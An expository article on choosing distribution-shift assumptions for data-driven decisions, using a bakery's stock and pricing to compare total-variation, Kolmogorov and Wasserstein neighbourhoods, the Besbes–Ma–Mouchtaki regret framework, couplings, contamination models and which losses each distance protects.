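# Choosing a distribution-shift model: what Wasserstein, Kolmogorov and total-variation neighbourhoods assume about how the future departs from the past

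## Why must anyone who learns from past data assume how the future may differ?

A distribution-shift model is an assumption about how the conditions in which someone uses a decision or prediction may differ from the conditions that produced the data behind it. Statisticians, operations researchers and computer scientists need such assumptions because their methods learn from past data but must work on future cases. Conditions change when customers change their habits, hospitals replace their scanners, or firms train a model in one city and sell it in another.

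A common form of the assumption is that the distance between the past and future probability distributions is no more than a fixed number, called the radius. The Wasserstein, Kolmogorov and total-variation distances are three usual choices, and a change that is small by one can be large by another. Besbes, Ma and Mouchtaki studied how this choice affects anyone who must act on past data in *Beyond IID*, which first appeared in 2022 and was published in *Management Science* in 2025. The example of a small shop is enough to introduce the basic concepts of their framework.

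### A shop and its records

A bakery must decide each morning how many loaves to bake before it knows how many its customers will want. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem. Kumar and Mouchtaki (2026), in *What is the Value of Censored Data?*, describe it with two costs: an overage cost c_o for each unit left unsold, and an underage cost c_u for each unit of demand that the shop cannot meet. If the baker makes a loaves and customers want D, the day costs

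c(a, D) = c_o · max(a − D, 0) + c_u · max(D − a, 0).

A function like this, which assigns a penalty to each pair of decision and outcome, is called a loss. Suppose an unsold loaf costs 1 and a missed sale costs 3.

The baker can treat tomorrow's demand as a random draw from a probability distribution, which lists the possible demands and the probability of each. The cumulative distribution function, F, gives the same information in another form. F(x) is the probability that demand is at most x, so it rises from 0 to 1 as x grows. Each past day supplies one sample. Suppose customers wanted 40, 45, 50, 50, 55, 55, 60, 65, 70 and 90 loaves over the last ten days. The sample version of F at x is the share of those days with demand of at most x, which is 0.7 at 60 loaves and 0.8 at 65.

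A baker who knew F could minimise average cost by ordering the quantity at which F reaches the critical fractile, c_u / (c_o + c_u), here 0.75. With only the ten days of data, the baker can instead use sample average approximation (SAA), which chooses the decision that would have done best on average over the past data. Machine-learning researchers call the same rule empirical risk minimisation. In the example it selects 65 loaves, which would have cost 19 a day on average, whereas 60 or 70 loaves would have cost 20.

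The same scheme applies to pricing. If a customer buys a cake whenever its price p is at most what they are willing to pay, the expected revenue per customer is p times the probability that a customer is willing to pay at least p. SAA chooses the price that would have earned the most from past customers.

We can judge such a choice by its regret, which is how much worse it does on the future distribution than the best decision for that distribution. This separates bad decisions from bad luck. Suppose a new bus stop adds ten loaves to every day's demand. The best order becomes 75 and still costs 19 on average, because demand varies as much as before. The old order of 65 now costs 23, so its regret is 4. Avoiding the other 19 would have required foreseeing each day's demand.

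### What more data leaves unknown

As independent samples from one distribution accumulate, their sample distribution function converges uniformly to the true one. After enough years, the baker would know the historical distribution almost exactly. If that distribution were the ten demands above, each equally likely, SAA would settle on 65 loaves, and the regret after the bus stop opened would still be 4. Feng (2026) observes in *Safety-Performance Frontiers in Data-Driven Monopoly Pricing* that a seller with more records likewise has less sampling error but still can't tell from them how much of a sales pattern will last.

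The plateau also appears in simulations. *Asymptotic Optimality in Data-Driven Decision Making* (2025) considers a new shop owner with no history, who must rely on records from several similar but slightly different businesses. As the sample grows in steps of ten, the average regret of the plug-in decision, which treats the estimated distribution as the true one, levels off well above zero.

Something similar can happen even when demand never changes, if the records are incomplete. A bakery that sells out at 60 loaves learns only that customers wanted at least 60. As Kumar and Mouchtaki point out, two demand distributions that differ only above the highest past stock level produce identical sales records, so more records of the same kind cannot remove the worst-case regret. In their calculations, a standard method for cut-off records, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, stopped improving after a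 few tens of observations. Replacing one of 50 observations with a day on which the shop had stocked enough to see the full demand reduced the worst-case regret by about 23.5%, and replacing five reduced it by about 61%. A shop facing a change in demand cannot use this remedy, because stocking more today does not let it observe next year's customers.

Suppose the baker assumes nothing about how the future relates to the past, except that demand never exceeds 100 loaves. Compare a future in which nobody comes with one in which customers want 100 loaves every day. The best order would cost nothing in either future, so an order of a loaves has a regret of a in the empty future and 3 × (100 − a) in the busy one. If the empty future has a weight of three quarters and the busy one a weight of one quarter, the weighted regret is 75 whatever a is. Whatever the baker orders, at least one of the two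 futures must therefore produce a regret of 75 or more.

The past records do not help, because they can be the same in both cases, and any rule based on them would then make the same choice. Choosing at random does not help either, because the weighted average stays at 75. The best available guarantee is therefore 75, which the baker can get by making 75 loaves every day and ignoring the records. Without an assumption about the future, data cannot improve the guarantee. Even this guarantee depends on the assumed cap of 100 loaves.

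*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) formalizes that last point. In its construction, the future distribution takes a very large value with very small probability, as if a hotel ordered thousands of loaves once every few years. The training data contain no such event. Limiting the average squared outcome limits the extra error, but more samples cannot make the remaining bound arbitrarily small.

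### Partial sight of the future

A baker may know who will live in the neighbourhood in future without knowing what those people will buy. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of problem domain adaptation. The learner has past cases labelled with their correct answers, but the future cases it receives are unlabelled. One popular assumption, covariate shift, is that the frequency of cases may change while the relation between a case and its answer stays fixed. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that this assumption is not enough for the learner to succeed. The past and future cases must also be similar, and at least one of the classifiers under consideration (rules that assign answers to cases) must make few errors on both.

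They also examined a natural fix, giving more weight to past examples that resemble future ones. Their proof constructs pairs of tasks that the learner cannot tell apart using its training data, where this reweighting greatly improves the result in one task and badly damages it in the other.

Allowing a learner to reject the future data does not help in the worst case. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) lets an algorithm reject future data that fail a test, but requires it to accept, with high probability, whenever the future cases have the same distribution as the past ones. Suppose two futures have exactly the same cases as the past, but the old answers still hold in one and every answer has flipped in the other, so that customers who used to buy no longer do and the rest now buy. The algorithm receives the same input in both futures and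 must usually accept it, yet a classifier that is nearly always right in one is nearly always wrong in the other.

Klivans and colleagues rightly call the example contrived, since few shops lose all their regular customers and gain everyone else. The argument shows only that any guarantee must include an assumption that rules out such futures. Their own positive results do this by assuming that a single classifier could do well on both past and future data.

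Philosophers call this difficulty the problem of induction. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* traces it to David Hume, who argued in 1739 that inferences from experience rely on a principle of uniformity, which holds that cases not yet observed must resemble those already observed. Logic cannot establish this principle, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction, and any argument for it from experience is circular, because it already assumes the principle. A baker who reasons that demand will hold steady because it always has is arguing in this circle. The mathematics of distribution shift does not solve this problem, but researchers use it to replace strict uniformity with a weaker premise, that the future will resemble the past to within a stated amount, and to work out which decisions are safe if that premise is true.

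### The neighbourhood and its radius

Statistics by default makes the strict assumption that samples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) and that future cases come from the same distribution. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) notes that most theory on learning personalised decisions, such as those in medicine or public policy, still measures regret under the distribution that generated the training data.

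A neighbourhood relaxes the i.i.d. assumption. Given a distance d between distributions and a radius ε, the neighbourhood, or ball, around a distribution μ contains every distribution ν with d(μ, ν) ≤ ε. At radius zero it contains only μ, which is the i.i.d. case. A larger radius allows more possible differences between past and future. Useful assumptions lie between radius zero and a radius that admits every distribution. The Kolmogorov distance, for instance, never exceeds 1, so a Kolmogorov radius of 1 admits every distribution, and the baker is back to making 75 loaves without looking at the records.

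One established use of a neighbourhood is distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). The decision-maker draws the ball around the historical distribution, or an estimate of it, and chooses the decision with the best worst-case result over the ball. The baker would choose the order that minimises the highest expected cost across the demand distributions in the ball.

### The framework of Besbes, Ma and Mouchtaki

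Besbes and colleagues put the unknown future distribution at the centre of the ball and let each past sample come from its own distribution. Monday's demand may come from one distribution and Tuesday's from another, as long as both lie within ε of the future distribution. They call this a heterogeneous environment. The journal abstract of *Beyond IID* gives unobserved confounders as a reason for it. These are influences on the data that nobody recorded and so nobody can correct for. For example, a road closure or a rival's special offer might have changed the bakery's sales on some days without appearing in its records.

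A policy, in this framework, is a rule that turns past samples into a decision, possibly a random one. It may use knowledge of the distance and the radius, though SAA uses neither. Write μ for the future distribution and ν₁, …, νₙ for the distributions behind the n samples. The expected regret of a policy is the gap between its average result under μ, taken over all the samples that it might have received, and the result of the best decision for μ. The worst-case regret is the largest value of that gap:

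worst-case regret = sup over μ, and over ν₁, …, νₙ within ε of μ, of | expected result of the policy under μ − best possible result under μ |.

The worst case is taken over distributions. An imagined adversary who knows the policy may choose μ and all the νᵢ, but the samples are then drawn at random, so the adversary cannot adjust the distributions after the draw. Most of the analysis lets n go to infinity, which removes sampling error and leaves only the damage caused by the difference between past and future.

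This quantity would be hard to compute with a different distribution for each day, but the central theorem of Besbes and colleagues makes the task much easier. It covers policies, such as SAA, whose decisions depend on the proportions in the record but not on its length. Under mild conditions on the distance, their worst-case regret in the limit is no greater than in a simpler problem, where all the samples share one historical distribution and the policy knows it exactly. Intuitively, a long record from many slightly different days looks like a record from their average distribution. If each day's distribution lies within ε of the future one, so does the average, under any of the three distances. The simpler problem is a form of DRO that uses regret instead of cost.

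The guarantees hold only if the decision-maker can compute how any decision would have fared on every past sample, which rules out a bakery that recorded only its sales and often sold out. They also require each past distribution to lie within the radius of the future one. Feng notes that limiting only the average past distribution's distance from the future distribution would be a different assumption, because single days could then lie much further from it as long as their differences cancelled out.

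The framework accepts any distance, but the paper on it concentrates on two, the Wasserstein and the Kolmogorov, which it says represent "contrasting inductive philosophies" about how the future might deviate from the past. In its description, a Wasserstein radius of ε allows every data point to be wrong by ε, while a Kolmogorov radius of ε allows a fraction ε of the data points to be wrong by any amount. Take a record of what 100 customers would have paid for a cake. Under the first philosophy, all 100 figures may be out by a few cents. Under the second, 95 are reliable, but the other five may bear no relation to what future customers will pay. Besbes and colleagues found that the choice of distance can decide whether SAA sets a tolerable price, though it matters much less for stock decisions. These descriptions of the two distances are only approximate, and the next section corrects them.

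## What does each distance assume has happened to the samples?

Descriptions such as "every data point may be wrong by ε" are about individual samples, but the three distances compare whole distributions. Next year's customers are different people from last year's, so nobody can look up how far each one moved. To relate a distance between distributions to changes in samples, mathematicians pair draws from one distribution with draws from the other and look for the pairing that needs the least change.

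### Definitions and couplings

Let μ and ν be two distributions on the real line, such as next year's demand and last year's, with cumulative distribution functions F and G. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, survey ten ways to compare distributions, including these three:

- TV(μ, ν) = sup over all events A of |μ(A) − ν(A)|
- K(μ, ν) = sup over all x of |F(x) − G(x)|
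- W(μ, ν) = ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx

The total-variation (TV) distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that μ and ν give to any event, for instance the event that demand is 40, 55 or 90 loaves. The Kolmogorov distance is the largest such difference over events of the form "demand is at most x", which is the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative curves. The Wasserstein distance is the area between those curves. TV and Kolmogorov distances are differences in probability and never exceed 1, while a Wasserstein distance is in the units of the data. TV radii from different papers may be on different scales because, as Gibbs and Su warn, some authors define the TV distance as twice the amount given here.

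The three distances measure the effect of the bakery's new bus stop differently. The stop raises each of the ten recorded demands (40, 45, 50, 50, 55, 55, 60, 65, 70 and 90 loaves) by 10 loaves. The Wasserstein distance, which is the area between the two cumulative curves, is therefore 10 loaves. The Kolmogorov distance, which is the largest vertical gap between the curves, is 0.4, because demand was at most 55 loaves on six of the old days but only two of the new ones. The TV distance is 0.5, the largest difference in probability that the two samples give to any event. For example, the event "demand is 40, 45, 50, 55 or 90 loaves" covers seven old days and two new ones.

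A coupling is a joint distribution for a pair (X, Y) in which X has distribution μ and Y has distribution ν. One coupling for the bus stop pairs each old day with a new day that is ten loaves larger. Another pairs old days of 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70 loaves with new days of the same size, and pairs the remaining days as 40 with 60, 45 with 65, 50 with 75, 55 with 80 and 90 with 100. In this second pairing, five days don't change and the other five move by 10 to 25 loaves. The average movement is ten loaves in both pairings, and we can't tell from the two distributions which pairing actually happened. A bound on a distance guarantees only that some coupling with the stated property exists.

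### Total variation: a small share replaced by anything

The TV distance equals the smallest probability, over all couplings, that X and Y differ. In any coupling, if an event A is more probable under μ than under ν, the excess must come from pairs in which X falls in A and Y does not, so X and Y differ in those pairs. The share of differing pairs is therefore at least as large as the gap in probability for every event. A coupling reaches this minimum by pairing the mass the two distributions share with itself, as the second bus-stop coupling did with half of the days.

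A TV radius of 0.01 means that old and new samples can be paired so that at least 99% are unchanged, while the rest can change by any amount. One customer in a hundred might now pay $10 million for a cake. But TV distance counts a tiny change as much as an enormous one. If each customer's maximum price is a whole number of dollars and inflation raises them all by one cent, no new value matches an old one, so the TV distance is 1.

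Statisticians often call this kind of shift Huber contamination, after a model Peter Huber published in 1964. In that model, the past data come from the mixture (1 − ε)μ + εH, where μ is the distribution of interest and H can be any distribution. Chao and Dobriban (2023), in *Statistical Estimation Under Distribution Shift*, write that TV perturbations correspond to Huber's model, but the correspondence is only approximate. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) points out that Huber's adversary can only add outliers, and that contamination in TV distance is strictly stronger.

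Suppose one future day in ten will be a market day with a demand of 90 loaves. If the bakery's records have Huber contamination with ε = 0.1, at least 0.9 × 10% = 9% of past days must still be market days, so a long record will show them. If the records are only within a TV distance of 0.1 of the future, they may contain no market days at all, because the past distribution can have that tenth of the probability mass at other demand levels.

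Two distributions lie within a TV distance of ε exactly when both are Huber contaminations of the same distribution at level ε. Moving from one to the other means removing the part peculiar to the first and adding the part peculiar to the second. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) also treats removal on its own, under the name subtractive contamination. An example is the record of a bakery that always closed on market days, which would be missing those days.

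### An adversary who sees the data first

In all these versions, the distribution changes before anyone draws a sample. Computer scientists often study a stronger adversary that acts after the samples are drawn. In the strong contamination model, which *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) describes, the adversary inspects n clean samples and replaces a fraction ε of them with values of its choice. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) expresses this rule as a bound on the TV distance between the clean and altered datasets, instead of between the underlying distributions.

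With ten days of records and ε = 0.1, an adversary who sees the records can alter only one day, but can choose the day that does the most harm. If each day is instead contaminated independently with probability 0.1, the bad days fall at random, and there are none about 35% of the time and two or more about 26% of the time.

Results differ on how much an adversary gains by seeing the data first. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) concludes that, for deciding which of two distributions produced a sample, adversaries who see the data are essentially no stronger than those who do not. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* gives a general result in the same direction. But *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) reports sharp separations between the two for tests about a mean. Seeing the data helps an adversary exploit accidents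 of a particular sample, so one would expect it to matter most when samples are scarce for the task. Besbes and colleagues assume an adversary who does not see the data first.

### Wasserstein: a limit on average movement

The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average movement, E|X − Y|, over all couplings. On the real line, the quantile coupling always achieves this minimum by matching the lowest value with the lowest, the median with the median, and so on. Under this coupling, the share of mass that crosses any threshold x is just the net share that has to cross it, |F(x) − G(x)|. Adding up these shares over all thresholds gives the average movement, so the Wasserstein distance equals the area between the curves F and G.

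Chao and Dobriban motivate this distance with the example of a classifier that labels hospital images of tissue samples as normal or cancerous. Hospitals use different imaging techniques, and this difference alters every image a little instead of creating a few outliers. Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2024), in *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions*, likewise call Wasserstein changes local and TV changes global.

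The usual Wasserstein distance limits only the average distance that samples move. Suppose a bakery has always sold exactly 50 loaves a day. A future in which it always sells 51 is at distance 1, and so is a future in which it sells 50 on 99 days out of 100 and 150 on the remaining day. Under a radius of ε, the share of samples that move by t or more can be at most ε/t. Unless the data are capped, samples can therefore move any distance, as long as few enough of them do.

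The assumption that every sample moves only slightly corresponds to another Wasserstein distance, the one of infinite order. The Wasserstein distance of order p is the smallest value of (E|X − Y|^p)^(1/p) over all pairings of X and Y, so long movements count for more as p rises. The infinite-order distance is the longest movement under the best pairing. For the bakery that always sells 51 loaves, every order gives a distance of 1. For the one with an occasional day of 150 loaves, order 1 gives 1, order 2 gives 10 and infinite order gives 100. A ball of higher order is therefore smaller at the same radius, and only the infinite-order ball rules out movements longer than the radius.

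Li and Mao (2022), in *A General Wasserstein Framework for Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization*, see disadvantages in both order-1 and infinite-order Wasserstein balls. An infinite-order ball around past samples contains only distributions whose values all lie within the radius of those samples, so it can't represent unbounded outcomes. An order-1 ball can contain distributions so dispersed that they look nothing like the data, and guarding against them may be overcautious. Intermediate orders don't fully solve the problem, because balls of order 2 or higher exclude every distribution with infinite variance. Li and Mao consider this a serious loss in finance, where extreme returns matter.

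They instead summarise the movements with other measures of risk. One version averages the movements of the worst-affected samples, say the top 5%. For the bakery with one day in a hundred at 150 loaves, that average is 20 loaves, between the order-1 value of 1 and the infinite-order value of 100.

The distance also doesn't specify how the samples' movements are related. Chao and Dobriban distinguish three cases. A constant shift moves every sample by the same amount, as the bus stop does. In an i.i.d. shift, all samples come independently from one altered distribution, as when only the busier days become busier still. A joint shift is the most flexible, since each sample's movement may depend on the other samples. The adversary could, for example, move only the smallest observation, or push all of them further in whichever direction the sample average already errs. For Wasserstein distances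 of any order, Chao and Dobriban show that the best achievable worst-case error is at least as large under an i.i.d. shift as under a constant one, and at least as large under a joint shift as under an i.i.d. one.

### Kolmogorov: a limit on changes of rank

A Kolmogorov ball of radius ε contains every future in which a fraction ε of the samples takes arbitrary values, but it also contains others. The common description of a Kolmogorov radius, that a fraction ε of the data points may be wrong by any amount, is therefore incomplete and better describes the TV distance. The TV distance considers every event of the form "at most x", along with other events, so the Kolmogorov distance is never larger than the TV distance. A Kolmogorov ball therefore contains the whole TV ball of the same radius.

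The Kolmogorov neighbourhood also contains futures in which every sample has changed. For example, 100 customers might be willing to pay up to $1, $2, $3 and so on up to $100 for a cake, and each might then lower their limit by 50 cents. None of the new limits equals an old one, so the TV distance is 1. But at any price, the share of customers who would pay at most that price changes by no more than one in a hundred, so the Kolmogorov distance is 0.01.

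What a Kolmogorov radius does limit is how far samples can move through the ranks. Suppose that the reference distribution has a continuous distribution function F, and that the other distribution function, G, is never more than e away from it. Draw a rank U uniformly between 0 and 1. Let X be the reference value at that rank, so that F(X) = U, and let Y be the value at the same rank in the other distribution, meaning the smallest y with G(y) ≥ U. This is the quantile coupling again. Then:

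1. G(Y) ≥ U, and F is at most e below G, so F(Y) ≥ U − e.
2. At points just below Y, G is less than U, so F is less than U + e there. F has no jumps, so F(Y) ≤ U + e.
3. Together these give |F(Y) − F(X)| ≤ e.

The quantity |F(Y) − F(X)| is the share of the reference distribution that lies between X and Y, so under the quantile coupling no sample moves across more than a fraction e of the reference mass. Conversely, if some coupling never moves a sample across more than a fraction e of the reference mass, then F and G differ by at most e everywhere. For a continuous reference distribution, the Kolmogorov distance is therefore an infinite-order Wasserstein distance that measures movement in ranks instead of dollars or loaves. "Every sample moves slightly" is a fair summary if "slightly" refers to rank.

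This view is consistent with the freedom to send a few samples anywhere. If the one of the 100 customers who would have paid $1 will now pay $1,000, we can pair the samples so that this customer overtakes everyone else. The quantile coupling instead pairs the $1 customer with the $2 customer, the $2 customer with the $3 customer, and so on, up to the $100 customer, who is paired with the $1,000 customer. Everybody then moves up by about one place. The last move is $900, but it passes no one, because nobody in the reference group would pay more than $100.

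A limit on rank can be strict in one part of the range and very loose in another. Suppose 90% of customers would pay between $19 and $20 and the other 10% between $20 and $500, with each group spread evenly over its range. A Kolmogorov radius of 0.05 lets a customer in the middle of the crowded part move less than 6 cents, since 5% of all customers lie within that span. In the sparse part, the same 5% covers $240.

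It follows that units are irrelevant. As Gibbs and Su note, the Kolmogorov distance stays the same under any increasing one-to-one transformation of the line. Someone who records demand in kilograms or on a logarithmic scale gets the same distance as someone who counts loaves. A Wasserstein radius has no such property. Changing from dollars to cents multiplies it by 100, and taking logarithms turns a limit on absolute changes into a limit on proportional ones. Choosing a Wasserstein radius therefore includes choosing a scale on which an error of one unit is equally serious everywhere. (The Prokhorov distance, a relative of both, lets every sample move slightly in the original units and a few move anywhere.)

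The argument about ranks works only if the reference distribution is continuous. Suppose a third of all customers would pay at most exactly $20. If that limit falls by one cent, all of them drop below $20 at once, and the Kolmogorov distance jumps to at least one third. This matters to sellers in practice because real customers favour round numbers.

### Which neighbourhoods contain which?

When all outcomes lie in a range of width M, the three distances satisfy

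W ≤ M · K ≤ M · TV.

The first inequality holds because the area between two curves over a range of width M is at most M times their largest gap. The second follows from the comparison of events above. Gibbs and Su prove the combined bound W ≤ M · TV directly through couplings, because a pair contributes no movement if its two values agree and at most M if they differ. Their argument also works in several dimensions, where M is the greatest distance between two outcomes.

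A TV ball of radius ε thus lies inside the Kolmogorov ball of radius ε, which lies inside the Wasserstein ball of radius Mε. For a bakery whose demand never exceeds 100 loaves, protection against a Wasserstein radius of 1 loaf covers every Kolmogorov shift of up to 0.01 and every replacement of up to 1% of days. It also covers many other shifts, so converting from one distance to another can be safe but far too cautious.

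Without a finite range, the Wasserstein part of the chain fails. In Gibbs and Su's example, a share 1/n of the mass moves from 0 to n. As n grows, the TV and Kolmogorov distances shrink towards zero while the Wasserstein distance stays at 1. If the same share moved to n², the Wasserstein distance would grow without limit.

In the other direction, a small Wasserstein distance does not by itself make the Kolmogorov distance small, but it does so if one of the two distributions is sufficiently spread out. Suppose that one distribution has a density no greater than B, so that no interval of length h contains more than Bh of its mass. Then

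K ≤ √(2 · B · W).

Ross (2011), in *Fundamentals of Stein's method*, proves this by replacing the sharp step at x with a steep slope, but we can also prove it by drawing a triangle. Let F be the curve with density at most B, and suppose G is higher than F by k at some point x. To the right of x, G can't fall and F can't rise faster than B per unit, so the gap takes a distance of at least k/B to close. The region between the curves therefore contains a triangle of height k and base k/B. Its area, k²/(2B), can't exceed W, the total area between the curves, so k ≤ √(2BW). If G is lower than F at x, the same argument gives a triangle to the left of x.

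For customers spread evenly between $0 and $100, the density is 0.01 per dollar, so a Wasserstein radius of $1 allows a Kolmogorov distance of at most √0.02, or about 0.14. A shift reaches the limit if every customer within a narrow band of prices drops to the bottom of the band, because the region between the curves is then exactly one triangle. But Gaunt and Li (2022), in *Bounding Kolmogorov distances through Wasserstein and related integral probability metrics*, point out that the bound is usually loose. When statisticians approximate the average of n independent draws by a normal distribution, the Wasserstein error shrinks like 1/√n. The square-root bound then guarantees only that the Kolmogorov error shrinks like n^(−1/4), although it also shrinks like 1/√n.

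Gaunt and Li also extend the bound to densities with infinite peaks. If the density near some value y₀ grows like |y − y₀|^(−a), with a between 0 and 1, the power of W in the bound drops from 1/2 to (1 − a)/(2 − a). With a = 1/2 the power is 1/3, so a small average movement limits changes in rank less tightly. In the customer example, the more sharply customers cluster around $20, the more of them a small change can move across a threshold.

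No similar condition on one density makes the TV distance small. Gibbs and Su observe that the TV distance between a discrete and a continuous distribution is always 1. For example, the number of heads in n coin tosses, suitably rescaled, converges in distribution to a normal as n grows, yet the TV distance between the two distributions stays at 1. Any finite set of past records also has a discrete empirical distribution, so a TV ball centred on that distribution cannot contain a continuous future distribution unless its radius is 1.

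There are two useful exceptions. When distinct outcomes are at least a distance s apart, any sample that changes must move by at least s, so TV ≤ W/s. A bakery that counts whole loaves has s = 1, so a Wasserstein distance of 0.05 loaves means at most 5% of days change. *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) lists the other exception, which applies when the same smooth noise blurs both distributions. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, the TV distance between the blurred distributions is at most about 0.4 × W/σ. This is because the noise turns two values a distance d apart into overlapping bell curves whose TV distance is at most about 0.4 × d/σ, and averaging this bound over the pairs in the best coupling gives the result.

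### Four shifts on three scales

| Shift | TV | Kolmogorov | Wasserstein (order 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the mass moves from 0 to 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 10 |
| Uniform data between 0 and 1, rounded up to a grid of n equally spaced points | 1 | 1/n | 1/(2n) |
| A normal distribution with standard deviation 1 shifts by 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.1 |
| All the mass moves from 1 to 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

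When 1% of the mass moves from 0 to 1,000, the cumulative curves differ by 0.01 at every point in between. The Kolmogorov and total-variation distances are both 0.01, while the Wasserstein distance is the area between the curves, 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. If the mass moved to one million instead, only the Wasserstein distance would change, to 10,000.

By contrast, rounding to a fine grid gives a large TV distance but small Kolmogorov and Wasserstein distances. Almost every value changes, and the rounded data fall on a finite set of points to which the uniform distribution gives no probability, so the TV distance is 1 for every n. Rounding uniform data up moves each value by at most 1/n, and by half that on average, so the Wasserstein distance is 1/(2n). At most a fraction 1/n of the values moves past any given point, so the Kolmogorov distance is 1/n. With n = 100, the Wasserstein distance is 0.005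 and the Kolmogorov distance is 0.01. The square-root bound would have given 0.1 for the Kolmogorov distance, ten times its actual value.

For the normal distribution, the TV and Kolmogorov distances are equal. The old density is higher everywhere to the left of the midpoint between the two peaks and lower everywhere to the right, so the event whose probability changes most is that a sample falls at or below the midpoint. Both distances depend on the size of the shift relative to the spread. If the standard deviation were 0.1 instead of 1, both would be about 0.38 for the same shift, while the Wasserstein distance would remain 0.1. As the spread shrinks towards zero, the TV and Kolmogorov distances rise towards 1.

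That limit is the last row of the table. *Revenue Maximization with Imprecise Distribution* (2019), a study of selling to customers whose valuations the seller knows only roughly, uses this kind of example against the TV and Kolmogorov distances. It argues that valuations of 1 and 0.99 are nearly identical, so a sensible distance should account for errors in value as well as probability. But a seller who charges exactly 1 would lose every sale if all valuations fell from 1 to 0.99.

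## Which losses are safe under which distance?

When all valuations fall from 1 to 0.99, a seller who charges 1 loses every sale, while one who charges 0.90 loses none. The harm from a shift depends on how the loss varies with the outcome, so a radius is useful for a decision only if every distribution within it gives that decision nearly the same expected loss. Each of the three distances guarantees this for a different class of losses, and a sketch of the loss usually shows whether it belongs to the class.

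### Distances as comparisons of averages

The three distances have a common form. Take a set 𝓕 of functions of the outcome, compare the average of each function under the two distributions, and keep the largest difference:

d(μ, ν) = sup over f in 𝓕 of | E_μ f − E_ν f |

Here E_μ f is the expected value of f when the outcome is drawn from μ. A distance of this form is called an integral probability metric, and the members of 𝓕 are its test functions. For the TV distance, the test functions are the indicators of events, which equal 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so their averages are probabilities. The Kolmogorov distance uses only the indicators of events of the form "the outcome is at most t". For the Wasserstein distance, the test functions are those with a Lipschitz constant (steepest slope) of at most 1, because Kantorovich and Rubinstein showed in 1958 that the largest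 difference in averages over these functions equals the least average movement.

Few real losses take only the values 0 and 1, but one can add many functions to 𝓕 without changing the distance. The average of two test functions, for example, can never differ between μ and ν by more than the larger of their two separate differences. Müller (1997), in *Integral Probability Metrics and Their Generating Classes of Functions*, studied the largest set that still gives the same distance, which he called the maximal generator. For the three distances it contains:

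- TV: every function with a range of at most 1, where the range is the highest value minus the lowest
- Kolmogorov: every function with a variation of at most 1, where the variation is the sum of all rises and falls
- Wasserstein: every function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1

Müller's proof for the Kolmogorov distance builds complicated functions from single steps. A staircase that climbs from 0 to 1 is a weighted average of single steps, and ever finer staircases approximate any increasing function between 0 and 1. A function that both rises and falls, by a total of 1, is a weighted average of one increasing and one decreasing function. The average of a single step differs between μ and ν by at most the Kolmogorov distance, and the same bound holds for every function built this way.

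### Range, variation and slope

A loss with a range of 50 becomes a TV test function once we divide it by 50, and the same trick works for variation and slope. Suppose that f gives the loss of a fixed decision for each outcome, and that the past and future distributions are within ε of each other. The expected loss then changes by at most:

- (range of f) × ε, if ε is a TV radius
- (variation of f) × ε, if ε is a Kolmogorov radius
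- (Lipschitz constant of f) × ε, if ε is a Wasserstein radius

The couplings of the last section prove the total-variation and Wasserstein bounds directly. If we can pair past and future outcomes so that only a fraction ε of the pairs differ, the average loss changes by at most ε times the range, because only those pairs contribute. If we can pair them so that they lie ε apart on average, the average loss changes by at most ε times the slope, because each pair contributes at most the slope times the distance between its members. The Kolmogorov bound follows from writing the loss as a sum of small steps up and down. A step of height h changes the average by at most h × ε, and the heights add up to the variation. Because Müller's classes are the largest possible, no smaller multiplier would work for every pair of distributions.

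The baker makes 65 loaves, pays 1 for each unsold loaf and 3 for each missed sale, and never faces a demand above 100. The cost falls from 65 at zero demand to 0 at 65 loaves, then climbs to 105 at 100 loaves. Its range is 105, its variation is 65 + 105 = 170, and its steepest slope is 3. The new bus stop moved demand by 0.5 in TV distance, 0.4 in Kolmogorov distance and 10 loaves in Wasserstein distance, so the bounds on the change in average cost are 0.5 × 105 = 52.5, 0.4 × 170 = 68 and 10 × 3 = 30. The actual change was 4, from 19 to 23. The bounds are loose here because they allow for every change in demand to move the cost in the same direction, whereas the bus stop made shortages worse but also reduced the number of unsold loaves.

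The three rules also require the outcomes to have different structure. The range rule works even for outcomes with no order, such as which kind of cake a customer picks. The variation rule requires outcomes on a line, and the slope rule requires a meaningful distance between outcomes.

### Losses on which the distances disagree

| Loss | Range | Variation | Steepest slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| A step from 0 to 1 at a threshold | 1 | 1 | infinite |
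| A straight line of slope s over a range of outcomes of width M | sM | sM | s |
| k swings from 0 to 1 and back over a width M | 1 | 2k | at least 2k/M |

If a vaccine spoils when its refrigerator reaches 8°C, the loss is a step function of peak temperature. Under a TV or Kolmogorov radius of 0.01, the share of spoiled batches can change by at most one percentage point. A Wasserstein radius, however small, doesn't guarantee this. If every refrigerator used to peak at 7.99°C and now peaks at 8.01°C, the Wasserstein distance is only 0.02°C, but all the batches spoil where none did before.

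The ranking reverses for an insurer that repays damage in full, up to $1 million a claim. The loss is a straight line with a slope of 1 and a range of $1 million. A Wasserstein radius of $100 limits the change in the average payment to $100, while a TV or Kolmogorov radius of 0.01 allows a change of up to $10,000. If a court awards triple damages, the slope, the range and both limits triple. Without a cap on claims, the range and variation are infinite, and no TV or Kolmogorov radius above zero gives any guarantee.

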